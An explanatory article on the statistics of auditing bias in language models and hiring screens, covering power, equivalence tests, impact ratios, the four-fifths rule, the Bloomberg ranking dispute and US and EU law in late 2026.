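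Publishing such a plan, known as preregistration, offers less protection with language models than with people. A psychologist can't know how volunteers will respond before recruiting them, but an auditor can run the whole study in private, find a prompt that gives the desired result and then register it. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the plan with a rule for picking a future model, then running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. In their data, 32 of the 44 hacks on the food diaries failed on the next model, as did 17 of 23 on a second task. Real effects they planted in the diaries were still about as easy to detect.

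For the diaries, a hack found on the old model carried over to the new one 27% of the time. About a quarter of all results passed on the new model anyway, so searching on the old one gave almost no advantage. But a quarter is far too many false findings, so the protocol also needs a stricter threshold.

An auditor who has to assess the product a company uses today can't wait for the next model, but she can develop her prompts on one set of base cases and names, then run the final version once on a set she has held back. Lin recommends this for prompts that classify text. In a bias audit, she needs to hold back names as well as résumés, because a gap that comes from one unusual name will reappear if she uses that name again. Her earlier search doesn't exaggerate the result on the held-back set, provided she reports that result whatever it is.

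Several choices are often equally reasonable. Two outcomes, three wordings, two temperatures and two rules for refusals make 24 possible analyses. The auditor can run them all and show every gap in order of size, which is called a specification curve or multiverse analysis. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied this method to software that predicts public health-insurance coverage, and found that evaluation choices alone could give the same model vastly different fairness scores. If 23 of the 24 analyses favour group A, the direction doesn't depend on one convenient choice, but the 23 aren't independent pieces of evidence because they share base cases and names.

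Thomas and colleagues object that an analyst can also choose which analyses to include. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reduces this problem by having AI agents with different viewpoints analyse the same data and logging everything they try. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) finds that such agents disagree about as widely as human research teams do, and that explicit encouragement can steer their conclusions, so researchers should publish the agents' instructions too.

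### How many answers does a small gap take?

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a gap of a given size. Auditors usually aim for 80% power at the 5% threshold. For two groups of independent yes-or-no answers, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the base rate and d is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Near a base rate of 50%, the formula simplifies to 3.92/d², so halving the gap quadruples the number of answers.

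Pairing reduces this number. If each résumé gets one answer per group and the two answers differ in a share s of the pairs, the auditor needs about 7.84 × (s − d²)/d² independent pairs.

| True gap | Independent answers per group | Pairs, if 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,700 |

Pairing helps most when a model rarely changes its answer. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. At that rate, an auditor could detect a 1-percentage-point gap with about 1,800 pairs.

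Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of answers needed. In the 4,000-answer example, many answers shared a name, so together they gave only about as much information as 800 independent answers. With that much clustering, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 50,000 answers per group, with the number of names increased in proportion. With only five names per group, no number of answers would be enough.

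The minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap that a design would usually find. For 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. It appears to be 4.4 points if the auditor treats her 4,000 answers as independent, but it is about 12 points once she allows for the choice of names and résumés. She therefore had little chance of finding the 4-point gap she was looking at.

Correcting for many tests also costs power. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, the auditor needs about twice as many answers.

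A pilot can supply the numbers for these formulas. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models refuse more requests when the prompt is labelled a safety evaluation. Their 20-item pilot compared three framings and found gaps in refusal rate of 11.8, 7.5 and 4.3 percentage points. From these gaps, they forecast that the full study would need 103, 274 and 884 items respectively. They plan to use 480, and either add items for the smallest gap or treat it as suggestive. The forecast of 103 may be too low, because the largest gap in a small pilot is likely to be an overestimate.

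### Significant but trivial

With two million independent answers per group and a base rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between groups is 0.05 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points is statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues had 1.9 billion data points, so they report the size of every significant difference in standard deviations and call anything below 0.2 negligible.

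The auditor has to judge the size of a gap by its consequences, which a convention based on a fixed number of standard deviations doesn't measure. If a million group B applicants pass through a screening system, a gap of 0.1 percentage points means that 1,000 of them miss out on an interview. If 200 apply to a small firm, the same gap will probably affect nobody.

### When an audit finds nothing

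A small audit can easily miss a large bias, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that a model is fair. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any gap larger than a chosen margin. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap at the top of the margin and one against a gap at the bottom. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The next table uses a margin of 2 points in either direction.

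| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | −4.4 to 5.4 | No | No |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the gap is real but small. In the third row, the result is inconclusive, although an auditor who looked only at significance would describe it the same way as the second row.

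The margin needs a justification. Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on the gaps Lukk had published, so they could check whether their data excluded an effect of that size. An auditor who sets the margin after seeing the results can make almost any gap look negligible. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much the wording of instructions affects model judges, states that it chose its threshold for a meaningful effect after seeing the first judge's results. An earlier version with three judges reported no meaningful effect for factuality, but with 24 judges, only four estimates fell within the threshold.

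The auditor can also calculate in advance whether a null result would be informative. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes such a procedure for detecting bias in a model's internal representations. The auditor chooses the smallest effect of interest and calculates the sample size needed to detect it. If her sample is smaller than that, the verdict is "underpowered", and she can't report that she found no bias.

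### An audit of pain treatment

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than white patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models repeat this pattern, and reported what they could rule out as well as what they found. Their second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with one reasoning setting. As in their first study, the models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids, with each patient's race and sex either stated or signalled by a name. The researchers compared white men with each of the other seven combinations of race and sex, making 1,386 comparisons in total.

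Twenty-five of the comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, but none survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Nearly half of the comparisons could not have survived it, because they used only six patients, and the smallest possible p-value in this test with six patients is 0.031. Leaving them out would not have changed the result, because even the smallest p-value in the study, about 0.0007, would have been too large to survive correction across the remaining 714 comparisons.

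The researchers also applied the Holm correction to smaller families, each containing the seven comparisons for one configuration, outcome and type of signal. Six differences remained significant, all from the 50 cases written by clinicians and all in favour of Black patients whose race the prompt stated. Pain ratings were about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher for these patients, and one model offered them opioids about 10 percentage points more often. But the six differences came from five of the 102 families that those cases provided, and chance alone could produce a false finding in about five families. The differences' shared direction is some evidence of a real effect, though three of the five families came from the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

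The researchers chose an equivalence margin of one point for the pain ratings, which is half of what counts as a clinically important change in chronic pain research. They chose 10 percentage points for the opioid decisions. They then tried tighter margins. The table covers the 238 comparisons for each outcome on the clinicians' cases.

| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin | Margin needed to cover all |
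|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 (1 point) | 238 (0.5 points) | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose recommended | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) | 15.7 percentage points |

The ratings give good evidence that any racial or sex difference on this task is small. The opioid results are weaker evidence, because a difference of 10 percentage points would matter to patients and the study could not always rule one out.

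Some of the null results also reflect a lack of room for a difference between groups. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinicians' cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B offered one in every response. Because its answers never varied, its minimum detectable effect comes out as zero, which isn't evidence of perfect sensitivity. In an early pilot, the descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. The researchers removed the ratings from the main studies because a model that copies the rating isn't assessing the patient's pain.

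When every group is compared with the same reference group, one unusual result in the reference group can look like several findings. In the first study, when names signalled identity, Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other identities slightly higher than that of white men. Most of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker.

Neither study was preregistered. The researchers finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, and added that study's equivalence tests after reviewers had read a draft. The second study reused the equivalence margins from the first, but the researchers looked at interim results while testing the analysis software. They call all the analyses exploratory.

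They also used one prompt wording, one temperature and short structured answers, so the results may not hold for a hospital system that reads long patient records. The reference answer in all 50 of the clinicians' cases is to offer the opioid at a low dose. The cases therefore can't show whether a model gives opioids more readily to one group when it should refuse.

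## Impact ratios, legal tests and what an audit should report

Young and Matthews based their margin for pain ratings on medical research. Auditors of hiring systems often take theirs from American employment law, which divides one group's selection rate by another's:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

In the 4,000-answer example, the model advanced 52% of applicants with group A names and 48% of those with group B names, so group B's impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, where a selection method screens out a disproportionate share of one group.

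The same results can look different when reported as ratios rather than as percentage-point gaps. The table uses figures from Bertrand and Mullainathan, Kline and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues.

| Who decided | White names | Black names | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Large American firms, 2019–21 | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
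| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40.5% | about 43.5% | 3.0 points | 0.93 |

The first and last gaps are almost the same size, but only the first gives a ratio below 0.8, because the employers in that case called back so few people. All three gaps are statistically significant, so a ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a decision-maker ignores race.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The employers in Boston and Chicago turned down 90.35% of white applicants and 93.55% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.97. An auditor should therefore publish both groups' rates alongside any ratio.

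### What the four-fifths rule is for

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines say the agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) explains that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at more closely. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if few people had applied.

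An adverse impact case, also called a disparate impact case, has three steps. The applicants first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out their group. The impact ratio is relevant only to this step. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

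Raghavan and Kim give an example of two firms that each hired 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have been 0.67 against men. Even at the larger firm, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

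Courts rely mainly on significance tests, and some also consider whether the difference is large enough to matter. Raghavan and Kim note that an impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for applicants to get past the first step of a disparate impact case.

The four-fifths rule was designed for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ, so it poorly suits an audit that swaps names on identical résumés. If a résumé does worse because it carries a Black-associated name, the closer legal concept is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race. The law has no 20% allowance for disparate treatment, so an auditor who finds a ratio of 0.92 after swapping names can't report that the model passed a legal test. It is unsettled how a court would establish intent when a model made the decision.

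### Bloomberg's ranking test

The best-known dispute about impact ratios in language models began in March 2024, when Bloomberg published an investigation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reporters prepared eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. They gave each résumé a name associated with a different combination of race and sex, shuffled the résumés and asked the model to rank the candidates. They used 100 names per combination and repeated the ranking 1,000 times per job. Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024) contains the data and code.

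Bloomberg reported that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups "to an extent that would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination", as quoted in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). The direction of bias varied by job, according to the reporters' project summary for the Online Journalism Awards, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. Black-associated names were the least likely to be ranked first for the financial analyst job, while the model favoured women's names for the human resources job.

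The largest reported difference appears to be for the analyst job. Asian women's names came first 17.2% of the time and Black men's names 7.6%, according to Best of AI's *ChatGPT isn't free of racial bias in job hiring* (2024), a summary of Business Insider's coverage. The impact ratio is therefore 0.44.

Aline Lerner of interviewing.io then tested the published counts for statistical significance. Her company runs practice interviews and introduces people who do well to employers, so it benefits when employers trust résumé screening less. The table shows the p-values from her *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*.

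| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| HR specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Lerner's own table contradicts her claim that Bloomberg's data contain no evidence of racial bias. Two of the four GPT-3.5 results are far too strong to be chance, even after a correction for all eight tests. The HR result may be mainly about sex, because her test compares all eight combinations of race and sex at once and can't separate the two. The analyst result is harder to explain that way, since Bloomberg found that Black-associated names did worst.

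Lerner's criticism of Bloomberg is stronger for software engineers. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first 11% of the time, "36% less frequently than the best-performing group". This implies that the best group came first about 17% of the time. In 1,000 rankings, a share that high would by itself give a p-value below 0.01, which doesn't fit Lerner's 0.47. Perhaps the best group instead came first 36% more often than Black women, or about 15% of the time, which would roughly match her p-value.

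### How far chance separates eight equal groups

If a model treats eight groups equally, each should come first in about 125 of 1,000 rankings. The standard deviation of each count is

√(1,000 × 1/8 × 7/8) = 10.5

With eight groups and a model that has no preference among them, the lowest count will average about 109 and the highest about 141, which gives an impact ratio of 0.77. About two thirds of such audits would produce a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group by chance.

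The ratio exaggerates differences here because it compares the unluckiest group with the luckiest. More rankings reduce the problem, but lowering the false alarm rate to 5% would take about 3,000 rankings.

Lerner's chi-squared test accounts for the number of groups. She subtracts 125 from each group's observed count, squares the difference and divides by 125, then adds up the eight results. An unbiased model will score 7 on average and exceed 14.1 only 5% of the time. For the analyst job, the reported shares for Asian women and Black men alone would contribute about 37.

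However, a p-value of 0.47 doesn't show that GPT-3.5 treated the eight groups equally when ranking software engineers. Suppose the model really put Black women first only 11% of the time and the other seven groups shared the rest evenly. An audit with 1,000 rankings would detect this about one time in seven, and reaching 80% power would require about 7,000 rankings. Lerner acknowledges in a footnote that a larger sample might have revealed bias.

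Lerner's test can also miss a pattern that runs across several groups. Bloomberg reported that GPT seldom put men's names first for the retail job, yet her p-value for that job is 0.22. If each of the four men's groups came first 115 times and each of the four women's groups 135 times, the eight-way test would give a p-value of about 0.49. A direct comparison of the totals, 460 for men and 540 for women, would give a p-value of about 0.01. An auditor who cares about sex as well as race should plan that comparison in advance.

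### Real screening decisions, one position at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-fifths rule to real applicants. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used machine-learning models that score how people play online games. These aren't language models, and the researchers measured disparities in actual recommendations instead of swapping names.

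Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. Pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same conclusion.

Pooling data across jobs can hide large differences between groups. Suppose one job accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, another does the reverse, and each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs. The impact ratio is 0.67 in each job but 1.0 in the combined data. Pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If three quarters of group A apply to the first job and the rest to the second, while group B does the reverse, the combined acceptance rates are 65% and 35%. The ratio is then 0.54, although each job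 accepts both groups at the same rate.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rate from the most selected group was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% met both conditions, and 10.6% still did after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact after the correction, and those positions received about 15% of Asian applications.

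If pymetrics had recommended applications from every racial group for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people. These counts make the size of the harm easier to judge.

These results are good evidence that the pooled figures were misleading. The exact percentages are less certain because only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The positions also aren't fully independent, because the data cover 555 models for 1,746 positions, so one model with a large disparity can account for several positions. The researchers also compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, which slightly raises the number of chance findings, as in the Bloomberg example.

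A more basic objection is that readers may mistake a screening result for a finding of discrimination. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, published in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the algorithm had produced "what federal guidelines define as discriminatory outcomes". But the guidelines treated adverse impact as discriminatory only if the employer couldn't justify the practice. Bommasani and colleagues say their evidence doesn't necessarily mean an employer broke the law. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory method was available.

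The objection limits what the study proves about the law, but the pooled audit is still flawed because it gave employers no reason to ask for a justification. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take a statement that a product "has been audited" at face value. She recommends that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants through the first stage to see how they fare, which would help show whether the screen rejects people who could do the job.

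### What the law asks in late 2026

The main federal law on employment discrimination in the United States is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the commissioners decided, by two votes to one, to withdraw the 1978 standards for employee selection, and the four-fifths rule with them. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the commission approved a final rule. The vote followed a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability.

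The EEOC's vote doesn't end that liability, because it is part of the statute. Applicants can still sue, and the courts never treated the four-fifths rule as decisive. The change mainly affects what employers can expect from the government. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes another vote by the EEOC, to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year. The agency had used those reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, so more of that work may now fall to applicants, journalists and researchers.

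In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law still applies the right test to automated screening, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Lerner's experiment shows why an employer might struggle to meet that test. She had GPT-4 rate the coding ability of several thousand people from their LinkedIn profiles. The ratings could only separate people with a 45% chance of passing a technical interview from people with a 50% chance. A company whose tool predicted so little would find it hard to justify a large gap between demographic groups.

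The most prominent lawsuit is against Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, including impact ratios. It sets no minimum ratio. The audit normally uses real applicants' records, with test data allowed when there are too few, so a name-swapping audit usually can't replace it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers have discretion over whether they consider themselves covered, and that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor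 merge data from many employers, which could hide the disparities the researchers found.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Providers must assess whether a system conforms to the Act before selling it and monitor it afterwards, though the Act doesn't set an impact ratio. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for hiring systems, so the date may have changed.

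None of these laws specifies how many names an auditor should use or how often she should repeat a prompt, so she has to give readers enough information to judge those choices.

### What a report should contain

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | The outcome, the formula and the population of prompts | They might otherwise take the effect of a name for a difference in who gets hired |
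| Cells | Every combination tested, with its number of prompts and usable answers | Uneven cells or missing answers can create a gap |
| Signals | Every name, label or passage of dialect | A signal may also suggest class, age or religion |
| Controls | The result of each control, in the same units as the gap | A harmless edit may change the answers just as much |
| Settings | The full prompt, temperature, reasoning mode and length limit | A company with other settings may get another result |
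| Model version and date | The exact identifier and the days of testing | A provider can change the model without changing its name |
| Unit of analysis | What counts as one independent observation, and how many there are | The 4-point gap in the example has a p-value of 0.01 or 0.29, depending on this choice |
| All tests run | Every comparison, including abandoned prompts and exclusions | One significant result in 100 means less than one in one |
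| Noise floor | How often answers change on identical prompts, for each group and outcome | A flip rate means little without it |
| Smallest detectable gap | The minimum detectable effect, after allowing for clustering | "No significant gap" may only mean that the audit was too small |
| Raw data | Every prompt and response, including refusals and errors | Other people can correct mistakes and test other explanations |

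Gao and colleagues report their audit carefully but leave out a noise floor. They publish their prompt, their temperature and the number of flips in each direction. They also state that they turned off hidden reasoning for the GPT-5 models, so a company that leaves reasoning on knows that the results may not apply to it. But they assume that temperature 0 makes every decision repeatable, which isn't always true of hosted models. Without a noise floor, readers can't tell how many of the flips came from the names.

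Bloomberg published its raw rankings, sorted by model version, job and date of collection, so Lerner could challenge the software engineering result, and readers can see that her table doesn't fully support her headline. Anyone can also use the files to count how often men and women ranked first for the retail job, which would settle the question her eight-way test leaves open.
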